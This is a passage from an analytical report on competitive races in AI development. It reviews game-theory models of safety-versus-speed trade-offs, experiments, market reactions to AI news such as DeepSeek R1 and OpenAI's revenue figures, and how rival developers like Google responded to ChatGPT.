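In Loury's model, however, past research has no effect on a company's present chance of success. No company can be ahead, so none has a reason to react to a rumour about how far a rival has got. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) objected in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that this isn't really a race, and worked out what happens when experience accumulates.

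In the starting model, two companies compete in a market where both would lose money if they stayed in until the end. The more experience a company has, the better its chance of a discovery. If one starts even slightly earlier, the other drops out at once. This is because the early starter will be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable whatever its rival does, and from then on it will never quit. The late starter foresees this, so it has no reason to spend money until then. It drops out even though it might have won by luck, with a chance that may be almost as good as the leader's.

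A company that is behind has a reason to stay in the race as long as it has some hope of becoming the favourite. Suppose the work has two stages, such as finding a promising method and then turning it into a product. A company that is behind in the first stage may complete it first by luck, and the former leader may then quit.

Fudenberg and colleagues also showed that a follower can overtake the leader because information arrives late. In this version, each company sees what its rival did in the last period but not what it is doing now. Each can take zero, one or two steps per period, and two steps at once cost more than twice as much as one. A company that is two or more steps behind drops out, and the leader then takes one step per period. If the gap is one step and the end is near enough, the follower sometimes drops out and sometimes takes two steps, and the leader sometimes takes two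 steps to keep it from catching up. If the companies are tied near the end, both take two steps.

For example, suppose the prize is 100, a single step costs 5 and a double step costs 15. A company with six steps left and no rival would take them one at a time, finishing in six periods at a cost of 30. Two tied companies with six steps left would both take double steps, finishing in three periods and spending 90 between them. Competition therefore halves the time and triples the total cost, but only if the companies are level or nearly level. A rumour could end the race by making tied companies believe that one is two steps ahead, or prolong it by hiding a real gap.

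This race continues because each side learns of the other's progress late. Without that delay, the follower quits as soon as it falls even slightly behind, because the leader can respond immediately to any attempt to catch up. In *Preemption Games with Private Information*, Hopenhayn and Squintani analyse races in which each side's progress is secret and changes unpredictably. They find that stronger patent rights do not necessarily lead companies to disclose more of their innovations.

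Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, predict that discouragement sets in more gradually. In their main model the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap closes. This suggests that both would speed up on a rumour that the follower had caught up, and slow down on a rumour that the leader had pulled away.

People in laboratory experiments have followed only part of this pattern. Zizzo (2002) tested the model in a paper also called *Racing with uncertainty*. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were only moderately behind, and races did not turn into monopolies as the gap grew. Tied players invested more when they were nearer the end, but investment generally rose with progress, so this may not have been a response to the tie. Kassab and Xie (2025), however, found in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* that average effort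 was highest among tied players. The experiments therefore give some support to the claim that close competition produces the most effort, but less to the claim that followers give up. An AI company that hears it is behind may well carry on longer than the theory predicts.

### Racing at the expense of safety

In the patent models, haste is an expense for the companies involved. With a dangerous technology, it may also harm other people. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models AI teams that can get ahead by taking fewer precautions.

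Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. The team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins and builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that this AI works properly; otherwise there is a disaster. When μ is high, capability matters more than reducing safety.

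A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 minus e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who builds the AI, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The teams settle on a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

The result depends on what the teams know. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these probabilities of disaster:

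| What each team knows | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0 |
| Only its own capability | 1/3 |
| Both teams' capabilities | 5/12 |

In this model, teams' knowing each other's capabilities makes the race more dangerous, which surprised the researchers. Suppose the leader's capability is 1.6 and the other team's is 1.5. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of half that number. The leader therefore chooses 0.8, and the risk of disaster is 20 percent. If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level can't exceed its lead of 0.1, or the second team will find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake. The leader therefore chooses 0.1, and the risk rises to 90 percent.

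If the second team's capability is 0.4 instead, a leader that doesn't know this still runs a 20 percent risk, while a leader that knows it can choose complete safety. Public knowledge of capabilities makes close races much riskier and lopsided races safer. In this example, the added risk in close races outweighs the reduction in lopsided ones on average.

Making capabilities public sometimes lowers the danger. With e = 0.5 and μ = 1.5, the risk is about 33 percent when each team knows only its own capability and about 30 percent when all capabilities are public. Armstrong and colleagues therefore advise more sharing when enmity is low and skill matters less, and more secrecy when either is high. Adding teams increases the danger when capabilities are public or when no team knows any capability, including its own. When teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a lot, adding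 teams reduces the danger, because only weak teams take large risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

Public knowledge is accurate in this model, but a rumour can be false. Suppose the leader is at 1.6 and hears that its rival is at 1.5, when the rival is really at 0.4. If the leader applies the rule for public knowledge, it will accept a 90 percent risk of disaster when it could have been completely safe and still won. A false report of a close rival could therefore be worse than either secrecy or the truth, though Armstrong and colleagues didn't analyse such mistakes.

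The model also doesn't specify when a team wins. A team that gives up safety gets a higher score, and some team always wins. The equations describe how much caution teams give up when they race, which is only indirect evidence about whether AI arrives sooner.

### When disclosure makes a race safer

The rule that the highest score always wins leaves no room for luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the same set-up, with two states as the competitors, but let the weaker side win sometimes. If the two performances (capability minus safety, as before) are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

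e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)).

Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity, and m is the race's decisiveness. A developer with a performance lead of 0.5 wins about 62 percent of the time when m is 1 and about 95 percent when m is 6. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the one used by Armstrong and colleagues.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare a race in which each state knows only its own capability with one in which both capabilities are public. Disclosure lowers the average risk when decisiveness (m) is low enough, although it makes no difference when m is close to zero, because neither state then gains anything by taking risks. Disclosure raises the risk when decisiveness and enmity are both high and capability matters enough relative to cutting corners (μ). In the case they plot, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, disclosure makes the race safer when m is below 6 and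 more dangerous when it is above 6, but that threshold applies only to those settings.

Decisiveness (m) has this effect because it determines how much a state gains by cutting corners in a close race. If two states are level and one gains 0.1 in performance by being less careful, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 73 percent when m is 10, but only to about 52 percent when m is 1. As m falls, states that know they are level soon decide the risk isn't worth taking. States that know only their own capability become careful more slowly, because the weak ones don't know whether their rival is just as weak or far ahead, and so keep taking risks.

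The risk is lowest when the states don't know even their own capabilities, though it may be no lower than when each knows only its own. Real developers test their models, so they can't choose this ignorance, although they may know little about which line of research will succeed.

The averages combine opposite effects, because disclosure calms states that turn out to be far apart and alarms those that turn out to be close. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the contest over long-range missiles in the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", hoping the United States would believe it was far behind and give way. He didn't show the missiles, and the Americans responded by building their own. By the time they learned in 1961 that their estimates of the Soviet arsenal were wrong, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet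 Union had 4. The example fits the model but doesn't test it, because the researchers chose it as one of four illustrations.

Whether a state gives up when it is behind also depends on how hostile the two sides are. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a competitor that is behind won't use a risky technology before catching up if the two sides are only moderately hostile or if it isn't very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in an earlier version of that work, a larger gap between competitors raised the risk when hostility was high and lowered it when hostility was low. This helps explain why the same rumour might discourage a company that can profitably sell something else but not a government that considers its rival a threat to its existence.

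Hype can do damage in two further ways in this model. First, it can make people think that progress will be rapid and certain, and so that small leads will be decisive. This makes cutting corners look worthwhile even if beliefs about the rival haven't changed. Emery-Xu and colleagues gave excitement about language models as an example, citing experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. The example is weaker now because progress has since been much faster than those experts expected, but the mechanism doesn't depend on it. Second, they suggest that a state might cut corners because it thinks its rival believes small leads are decisive, even if it doesn't believe this itself. Hype can therefore affect a developer that doesn't believe it, if that developer thinks others do.

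### An experiment on falling behind

These models assume that competitors calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, released in July, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a simple version of the race for money. They recruited 471 participants online; 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338.

Participants played in pairs, each representing a company in a race for technological supremacy. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more in that round, whatever the opponent did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that it had a 20 percent chance of ending each round. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and the players split the prize if they were level.

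A winner who had chosen Unsafe might lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60 percent group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

Participants chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time whether the maximum was 60 or 90 percent, although the researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent. A group added later, with a 10 percent maximum, chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. (One caption in the paper reverses this difference.) A separate test of willingness to gamble did not predict who would choose Unsafe.

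The clearest of the other patterns was that participants copied their opponents. In one version of the analysis, the odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so, which would raise an even chance to about 70 percent. A different regression, which allowed for some pairs being more aggressive than others throughout, gave a much smaller effect that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

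The evidence is weaker for the title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe choices. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step a participant was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely significant when the analysis included each person's first choice (p = 0.048) and not significant when it didn't (p = 0.113). Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect was reversed, and those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

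Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population whose members tend to copy successful strategies. When this tendency was strong, always choosing Unsafe did best at a 10 percent maximum. At 60 percent the best strategy was to start with Unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90 percent it was to start with Safe and then copy the opponent. However, the simulation matched the real participants most closely when success had very little influence on which strategies its members copied. The simulation offers a possible explanation of the participants' behaviour but not strong evidence for it.

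The experiment has other limits, many of which the researchers acknowledge. They found the effects of copying and race position only after their predictions had failed, and they warn that these findings don't prove cause and effect. They ran the three groups at different times and with different mixes of nationalities. The danger fell only on the player who took the risk, whereas an AI accident could harm many people. Nobody could leave the race, so the experiment couldn't show whether followers would give up.

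Participants could see their opponent's position, earnings and last move on the screen, so they never had to decide whether to believe a rumour. This is the most important limit for a theory of rumours. If the copying effect is real, it is relevant to the later part of the A and B example, in which one developer's visible haste makes the other hurry, but not to how a rumour starts the process.

### What the models leave out

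None of these models includes a false rumour that people believe. Competitors may lack information, but what they learn is correct. Fudenberg and colleagues deliberately consider only outcomes in which no company is fooled by empty threats. Real developers can be mistaken, and their rivals may want them to be. A leader benefits if followers think it is too far ahead to catch, while a follower benefits if the leader thinks there is nothing to worry about. Boasting is risky for the leader, because a boast that persuades rivals only that it is close gives them the strongest reason to hurry.

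Developers also hear rumours repeatedly and can learn how reliable they are, which a one-off model can't represent. In the worked example, a developer that starts at p = 0.2 will ignore any rumour that is less than about 2.7 times as likely to circulate when it is true as when it is false. A series of false alarms could lower the developer's estimate of that ratio below the threshold, and a series of confirmed rumours, like those about AI and mathematics in 2026, could raise it above the threshold.

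In most of the models, the race also ends when somebody wins. Askell and colleagues point out that AI may instead be a race with no finish line, in which companies keep trying to stay ahead. They add that being first may not be worth much, since later entrants can use the leader's research and learn from its experience with customers. OpenAI's rivals had models comparable to o1 within months. If winning is worth 50 instead of 100 in the worked example, speed is worth at most 15, which only just covers its cost even when the developer is certain that its rival is close. The decision to speed up therefore depends as much on believing that the prize is large and lasting as on believing that a rival is close, and hype can encourage both beliefs.

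Most of the examples have two competitors, but a rumour about one AI company reaches all the others, and its effect on the field depends on how they all respond. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models an industry in which companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same resources among more companies makes the industry as a whole faster and more dangerous. When the market is large enough, companies race towards artificial general intelligence even though, on average, they expect to be worse off for reaching it.

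A rumour can also carry technical information. News that something is possible may show rivals that a line of research is worth pursuing, which improves their chances of success however fast they work. The race models leave this out, since competitors in them learn about one another's progress but not about the problem itself.

Finally, how fast a developer can go depends on its resources. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat each side's capability as fixed because they consider a race too short for a state to increase its budget much. But an AI company may be able to raise billions in a few months. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources per company always bring forward the expected arrival of artificial general intelligence. A rumour might therefore speed up development without frightening any rivals, if it persuades investors to pay for more chips and staff.

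## How publicity moves investment

Investors can buy or sell shares within minutes of AI news, while a developer needs months to hire a team or open a data centre. Publicity can speed up development through investment only if it raises the profits that investors expect, so that they pay more for shares in the developer or lend to it at a lower rate. The developer then has to raise money on these better terms and spend it on chips, data centres and researchers that it could not otherwise have afforded.

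### From a share price to a data centre

Suppose investors value a developer at $100 billion and it sells new shares to raise $10 billion. The buyers end up with 10/110 of the company, or about 9 percent. If excitement first doubles the valuation to $200 billion, the existing owners can give up less than 5 percent for the same $10 billion, or give up 9 percent as before and raise $20 billion. A high valuation also helps with recruitment, because the company can offer staff valuable shares instead of cash.

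Publicity doesn't always bring a developer more money. People who trade existing shares pay one another, so a company gains nothing from a higher share price until it sells new shares, borrows more cheaply or pays somebody in stock. A private company may go months without doing any of these, and the excitement may pass in the meantime. The news may also raise the value of a company other than the developer, such as a customer that expects to save on wages.

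Even a developer that raises the money may not be able to spend it quickly, because chip factories and power supplies take years to expand. When chips are scarce, a richer developer mostly outbids the others, so its work may speed up while the field as a whole gets no more computing power. It may also use its new chips to serve customers and leave its research budget largely unchanged.

### How an event study works

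Economists know most about the first step, from news to prices, because share prices are public. In an event study, they compare a share's return just after a piece of news with the return expected from the market's general movement. Suppose a share usually moves 1.5 percent for every 1 percent the market moves. If the market rises 1 percent and the share rises 4 percent, the expected return is 1.5 percent and the other 2.5 percent is the "abnormal" return. Economists add up the abnormal returns over several days and average them over many companies or events, so that the effects of unrelated news tend to cancel out.

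Researchers measuring how an announcement affects investment have to choose how many days to include. A short window misses leaks before the announcement and slow reactions after it, while a long one also picks up the effects of other news.

Rumours complicate the method, because a share price reflects how likely investors think a claim is to be true. Suppose a breakthrough would make a company worth 20 percent more, and investors think a rumour of it has a one in four chance of being true. The shares should rise 5 percent. If the company then confirms the breakthrough, they should rise another 14 percent, and if the rumour proves false, they should fall about 5 percent. A rise on a false rumour therefore doesn't prove that investors were foolish. A confirmed breakthrough may also barely move the price if most investors already believed the rumour.

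### Dotcom names and ChatGPT

The best evidence that a label alone can raise a share price comes from the internet boom. Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001), in *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, studied companies that changed their names to internet-style "dotcom" names. In the ten days around the announcement, their shares earned abnormal returns of about 74 percent. The gain was similar however much of a company's business already involved the internet, which makes it less likely that investors were responding to a real plan to move online.

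Cooper and colleagues found no sign that the gains reversed. However, the companies changed their names in 1998 and 1999, when internet shares were still booming, so the finding doesn't show that the gains survived the crash of 2000. The study also measured share prices, and a company that became more valuable by changing its name did not necessarily build anything with the money.

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a product anyone could try, in November 2022. In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) estimated how much of each company's work generative AI could affect, based on its employees' tasks. Buying shares in the most exposed companies and betting against the least exposed would have earned 5 percent in the two weeks after the release. A later version (Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues, 2024) put the return at 0.44 percent a day, or about 4.5 percent over ten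 trading days. The effect was stronger for companies that held a lot of data, and separate from any gain to companies whose products involved AI.

Investors were therefore rewarding likely users of the technology. That doesn't fund developers directly, though it can help them eventually if those users become paying customers.

### AI releases and bond yields

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) looked beyond technology shares to US government bonds. A bond's yield is the buyer's annual return, and it falls when the bond's price rises. Since these bonds pay no share of AI profits, a change in their yields around AI news suggests that investors have revised their view of the whole economy.

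The latest version of the study, from July 2026, covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Much of the fall came in the two or three weeks before a release. Outside experts had early access to some of the models, so leaks could explain the early fall, although the study did not trace any.

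To check whether chance could explain the result, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. With a window of 15 trading days on either side of the release, and allowing for the number of bonds they tested, a result this extreme would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time. With 30 days on either side, the figure rose to 13 percent, which is not significant by the usual standards.

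They also sorted the releases by how a forecast moved on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier at the time of 17 releases and later at the time of 13. Yields fell significantly only around the first group, which seemed to be good news about the pace of progress.

The fall in yields is puzzling. In standard theory, people have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or fear that AI will kill them, so either belief should push yields up. Andrews and Farboodi consider several explanations, including that AI may enrich wealthy households, which save a lot and buy safe bonds, but they can't tell from their data which is right.

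Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, showed that the result depends heavily on which models are included. He studied 47 releases, 24 of closed models and 23 of open models, which anyone can download. Bond yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the closed releases and rose by about the same amount around the open ones. Across all 47 releases, the effect was roughly zero. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later, which makes it harder to interpret the bond results as a response to faster technical progress.

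Andrews and Farboodi found no systematic movement after big AI releases in either the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, or the shares of Nvidia, whose chips many developers use. Some releases did move Nvidia's shares sharply, but they were exceptions. Share prices therefore give little support to the idea that every big release sets off a rush of investment.

### DeepSeek R1 and Nvidia's fall

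On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. Researchers noticed at once, but most of the public noticed only a week later. By 27 January, according to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US App Store. That day Nvidia lost about $589 billion in market value, which *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls the largest single-day loss in stock market history.

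*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) attributes part of the fall to claims about cost. DeepSeek said that training the model underlying R1 cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments, compared with a widely cited estimate of $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. DeepSeek also charged $2.19 per million tokens of output (tokens are the fragments of words that models process), while OpenAI charged $60 for the same amount from a preview version of o1. If developers could build and run good models this cheaply, they might need far fewer of Nvidia's chips. Later analyses raised doubts about DeepSeek's figures.

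Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent between the close on Friday 24 January and the close on Monday, while the S&P 500 fell 1.5 percent. Even if Nvidia usually moved twice as much as the market, the market's decline would account for a fall of only 3 percent. Shares in Meta, which buys large numbers of chips, rose 1.9 percent, which would make sense if investors thought AI was about to become cheaper. On Tuesday Nvidia rose almost 9 percent, recovering more than two-fifths of its loss.

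Investors could have acted sooner, since R1 had been available for a week and DeepSeek had published the $5.6 million figure in December. The delay could mean that they reacted to the publicity, but they also had new information by 27 January, because outside analyses and figures on the app's popularity had started to circulate. Rival developers had a different reason to pay attention, because a follower had caught up with o1 so quickly.

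The fear of weaker chip sales proved wrong, at least over the next year and a half. Taboga reports that Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the three months ending in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same months a year later. These figures show no lasting effect on chip purchases from one of the most dramatic days in stock market history. Cheaper AI led people to use more of it, and newer models that work through long series of steps needed more computing power for each task.

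#### A comparison with Kimi K3

In July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, which was also close to the best American models. The S&P 500 again fell 1.5 percent over the days that Taboga examines, but this time Nvidia lost only 4.6 percent. The shares of two of Moonshot's Chinese competitors fell the most, Zhipu's by 35 percent and MiniMax's by 17 percent. Moonshot's prices were closer to those of the leading American models, and it did not claim to need far fewer chips, so investors had less reason to worry about Nvidia and more to worry about companies selling similar models.

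These are raw price changes, not adjusted for overall market movements as they would be in an event study, and companies were reporting their earnings on both occasions. In July investors were also reassessing chip shares in general, and the war between the United States and Iran had escalated again. Taboga therefore doesn't treat the figures as effects of the releases. The contrast between the two lists of losers is still hard to explain if investors simply sell everything connected with AI whenever a Chinese model is in the news.

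The release also seems to have changed which developers could raise money cheaply. Within days, Moonshot was reportedly planning to list its shares in Hong Kong at a valuation of about $30 billion, or 100 times its annual recurring revenue. Zhipu would have raised 35 percent less than before by selling the same number of new shares. Publicity about one developer can therefore make it harder for another to pay for its research.

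Publicity soon brought Moonshot more demand than it had the computing capacity to meet, so the company temporarily stopped accepting new subscriptions.

### The leak about Claude Mythos

In March 2026, an unsecured data store exposed details of Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had not released, and of a new, more expensive tier of models called Capybara. Fortune reported the leak, and shares in cybersecurity companies fell on 27 March. Kumaresan (2026), in *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble*, linked the falls to worries about what the model could do.

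The model was real, but its meaning for these companies was less clear. According to Hargreaves Lansdown's *US cybersecurity stocks slide as Anthropic accidentally leaks details*, analysts at the bank Berenberg said the functions under discussion were not new in principle. Claude could already look for flaws in software while programmers were writing it, which is only one part of the security business. Analysts at Stephens, an investment bank, thought a model like Mythos might increase the threats companies face rather than reduce their need for protection, which would perhaps have been a reason to buy security shares.

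A month earlier, Anthropic had announced an experimental tool that scans code for flaws and suggests fixes. B2B News' *Cybersecurity stocks slump on AI fears* (2026) reported larger share price falls at most of the same companies.

| Company | Fall after the code scanner, February 2026 | Fall after the Mythos leak, by 15:15 GMT on 27 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | nearly 10% | 5.4% |
| Zscaler | nearly 10% | 5.6% |
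| Netskope | 12% | 6.3% |
| Tenable | 12% | 8.3% |
| Palo Alto Networks | 3% | 5.5% |

Secrecy therefore doesn't seem to have made the news more frightening to investors, although two episodes are too few to be sure. The shares had already fallen once on similar fears by March, so the price may have reflected part of the effect of Mythos before the leak. Neither column is adjusted for movements in the wider market.

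*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) presents event studies of AI news, including announcements by Anthropic. Around 24 February, trading in shares of the service vendors it examined was roughly double the usual level. Only some of this trading came with sharp price falls, which suggests that investors were distinguishing between business models. But trading also roughly doubled in the comparison group, so much of the increase may have had a cause other than the AI news.

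Anthropic was not publicly traded in March, and it received nothing when CrowdStrike's share price fell. The sell-off could have helped Anthropic indirectly by convincing its investors that it was about to take business from an established industry. Share prices alone can't show whether this happened.

### The correction to OpenAI's revenue

Publicity can also make a developer's revenue look larger than it is. On 29 September 2026, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based on unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. Nine days later the Financial Times reported a figure of almost $50 billion, which a source confirmed to Reuters, according to KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. Annualised revenue is a projection that assumes recent sales will continue for a year. A company that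 sells about $4.2 billion in September has annualised revenue of $50 billion, even if it has never sold that much in a year.

*OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) explains that the difference came from two ways of counting sales through partners, not from lost business. Suppose a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, which keeps $20. Anthropic would report revenue of $100 and list the provider's $20 as an expense, while OpenAI, for certain partner sales, would report only its own $80. Both methods comply with American accounting rules. The higher figure was an attempt to count OpenAI's sales the way Anthropic counts its own, so that investors could compare the two companies.

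Investors still sold shares when OpenAI's lower revenue figure came out. Wheatley (2026), in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*, reports that the Nasdaq, an index with many technology companies, fell 1.25 percent in its worst day since mid-August. Oracle, which has multibillion-dollar contracts with OpenAI, fell 5.5 percent. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell 8 percent, and Nvidia fell 2.9 percent. Share prices had already opened lower, so the report didn't cause the whole decline, but Wheatley notes that the falls accelerated after it.

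This reaction may have been rational. Anyone who had thought OpenAI kept the full $70 billion learned that it had less money to pay its suppliers, but people who understood the accounting learned very little, since OpenAI reported rapid growth under both methods. For nine days, whether the most prominent measure of demand for AI was too high or about right depended on a definition that most readers never saw.

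### Spending, chips and debt

A single day's share price matters less to the pace of development than what companies commit to spend afterwards. The fall in Nvidia's share price on 27 January 2025 didn't cancel any orders by itself. According to a prospectus that Reuters saw and Mills cites, Anthropic has promised to pay $518 billion for cloud services, computing and infrastructure, about eight times its annualised revenue in July 2026. Both Anthropic and its suppliers are relying on its sales becoming much larger.

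After the DeepSeek crash, Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose by about 86 percent in a year, which means that its customers were buying far more chips than before and not just announcing plans.

Even these sales don't measure research directly. Revenue can rise because chips become more expensive, and companies use some of the chips only to run models for customers.

Companies are increasingly paying for this equipment with borrowed money. The largest cloud companies used to have plenty of cash and little debt, but in 2026 they began selling large amounts of long-dated bonds, including a 100-year bond from Alphabet, Google's parent company. At the US Federal Reserve's October meeting, nearly all members expressed concern about the growth of AI debt and "complex and opaque financing structures". The Bank of England had warned a year earlier that leading AI companies might be overvalued, and that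 their valuations could fall further if the infrastructure proved too expensive.

The bond studies suggest that model releases have only a small effect on the cost of this debt. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields on safer corporate bonds also fell around releases that seemed to be good news about progress. A fall of 0.1 percentage points would save a borrower $1 million a year on every $1 billion of debt, which would hardly change its plans. Lenders' willingness to lend on this scale at all matters far more, and it depends on expectations built up over years.

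Debt also changes what happens if a promised model is late or disappointing. A shareholder who overpaid for a stake in the developer takes the loss, and the developer keeps the money. A lender still expects repayment on schedule, so a company that borrowed during a period of hype may later have to cut its research to pay its debts.

### Does money follow attention or ability?

AI investment may be rising because attention attracts money before there are results to justify it, as it did for companies with dotcom names, or because investors are responding, sometimes clumsily, to technology that works and customers who pay for it. Both can be true of the same company. If attention is enough to attract money, a company can raise funds on a false story and use them to build a data centre. But if investors are responding to what the technology can do, a false story should have little effect once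 people can test the product.

Growth in use supports the second reading. Taboga estimates that weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. Use of closed models from the four leading American developers grew nearly fortyfold, even though their share of the traffic fell from 64 to 23 percent. Token counts exaggerate the growth in useful work because newer models use more tokens for each task, but customers are paying for many of those tokens.

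Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, used OpenRouter's records to test whether the share gains were only hype. They measured the weekly growth in AI use from January 2024 to April 2026 and identified which companies' shares tended to rise when use grew faster. Shares in the fifth of companies with the strongest link then returned about 0.6 percent a week more than shares in the fifth with the weakest. The gap was about 0.7 percent after the researchers allowed for Google searches about AI, which suggests that public attention was not the whole explanation.

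Borri and colleagues found that news affected share prices. In the five days around releases by leading developers, the shares most strongly linked to AI use beat those most weakly linked by 1.7 percent, or by 0.9 percent after adjusting for other known patterns in share returns. But the weekly gap was still about 0.34 percent when they left out the weeks of those releases. It was also larger when they measured use by experienced customers rather than by less experienced ones, who are more likely to be trying something they have read about.

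This is good evidence that investors respond to more than headlines, though it has limits. OpenRouter handles only about 2 percent of the world's AI use, and its customers are probably more expert than most. AI shares also did unusually well during the period. Use is not entirely separate from publicity either, since people may start using a model, or tell their staff to, because of the excitement around it.

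Nvidia's sales show that developers and cloud companies kept buying chips after DeepSeek, but not whether hype drove the purchases. A company that bought too many chips because of hype would add to Nvidia's revenue just as much as one that needed them. Revenue from AI companies' final customers is a better test, especially if those customers renew their contracts after the novelty has gone.

The most useful cases are those in which a developer receives much more or much less attention than its models' abilities warrant. If a developer raised money on a rumour that later proved false, researchers could check whether its investors withdrew and whether it cancelled its chip orders. They could also check whether developers of capable models that received little coverage struggled to raise money. DeepSeek comes close to such a case because R1 was available for a week before most investors reacted,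 but outside analyses and publicity arrived together at the end of that week, so their effects are hard to separate.

To connect any of this to the speed of development, researchers would also need to know what a developer planned to spend before the publicity, how much more it raised because of it, and how it divided its chips between research and customers. AI companies rarely publish these figures.

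## How rival developers respond

A developer that thinks a rival has overtaken it can bring a release forward, cut its testing, move researchers to another project, hire the rival's staff, announce something it hasn't finished, or give up. Journalists have documented most of these responses, usually from leaked memos and unnamed employees. The companies often accept that they took these steps but deny that the rival was the reason.

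### The rumour before ChatGPT

The release of ChatGPT may be the best-documented case of a developer hurrying because of a rumour. In autumn 2022 OpenAI was preparing GPT-4, its next large model. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic a year later that staff had begun to hear that Anthropic was building a chatbot. According to Kevin Roose of The New York Times, OpenAI's executives worried that rivals would release chatbots before GPT-4 was ready. In mid-November they told staff to quickly release one built on an older model, and ChatGPT was public 13 days later.

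The rumour was true. Anthropic had trained an early version of Claude that summer and was holding it back. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so the rumour may have brought OpenAI's chatbot forward by three or four months. The executives also released the chatbot to get user feedback that would help them improve GPT-4.

### Google's code red of December 2022

Google's management responded to ChatGPT by declaring a "code red", Grant and Metz reported in The New York Times in December 2022. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, redirected the work of numerous groups, and Google reassigned people from research, Trust and Safety, and other departments until a conference expected in May, to help develop and release AI products. Pichai later said that he had not used the phrase "code red" himself, but he didn't deny that somebody had, according to Fortune (2023).

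Google knew such a chatbot was possible before ChatGPT came out. Its researchers had invented the underlying technology, and it had already built LaMDA, a chatbot that Grant and Metz thought could rival ChatGPT. But chatbots mixed fact with fiction, and they threatened the advertising that brought in more than 80 percent of Google's revenue, because a person who gets a direct answer has less reason to click on an advertisement. Google learned from ChatGPT's success that huge numbers of people would use a chatbot despite its mistakes.

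Tabahriti reports in *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback* that Google also asked its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, for help, and that they met executives in December 2022. The company hoped to launch more than 20 products in 2023, according to *Fearing ChatGPT, Google enlists founders Brin and Page in AI fight*. The New York Times also described a "Green Lane", a faster route through fairness and ethics reviews, and a plan to "recalibrate" how much risk Google would accept in a release.

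#### Bard

In January 2023 The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that Microsoft planned to add OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, one day before Microsoft presented the new Bing. At first only selected testers could use Bard. Google's advertisement included an answer from Bard that wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Another telescope had taken that picture in 2004. Reuters pointed out the mistake on 8 February, and shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell nearly 8 percent that day.

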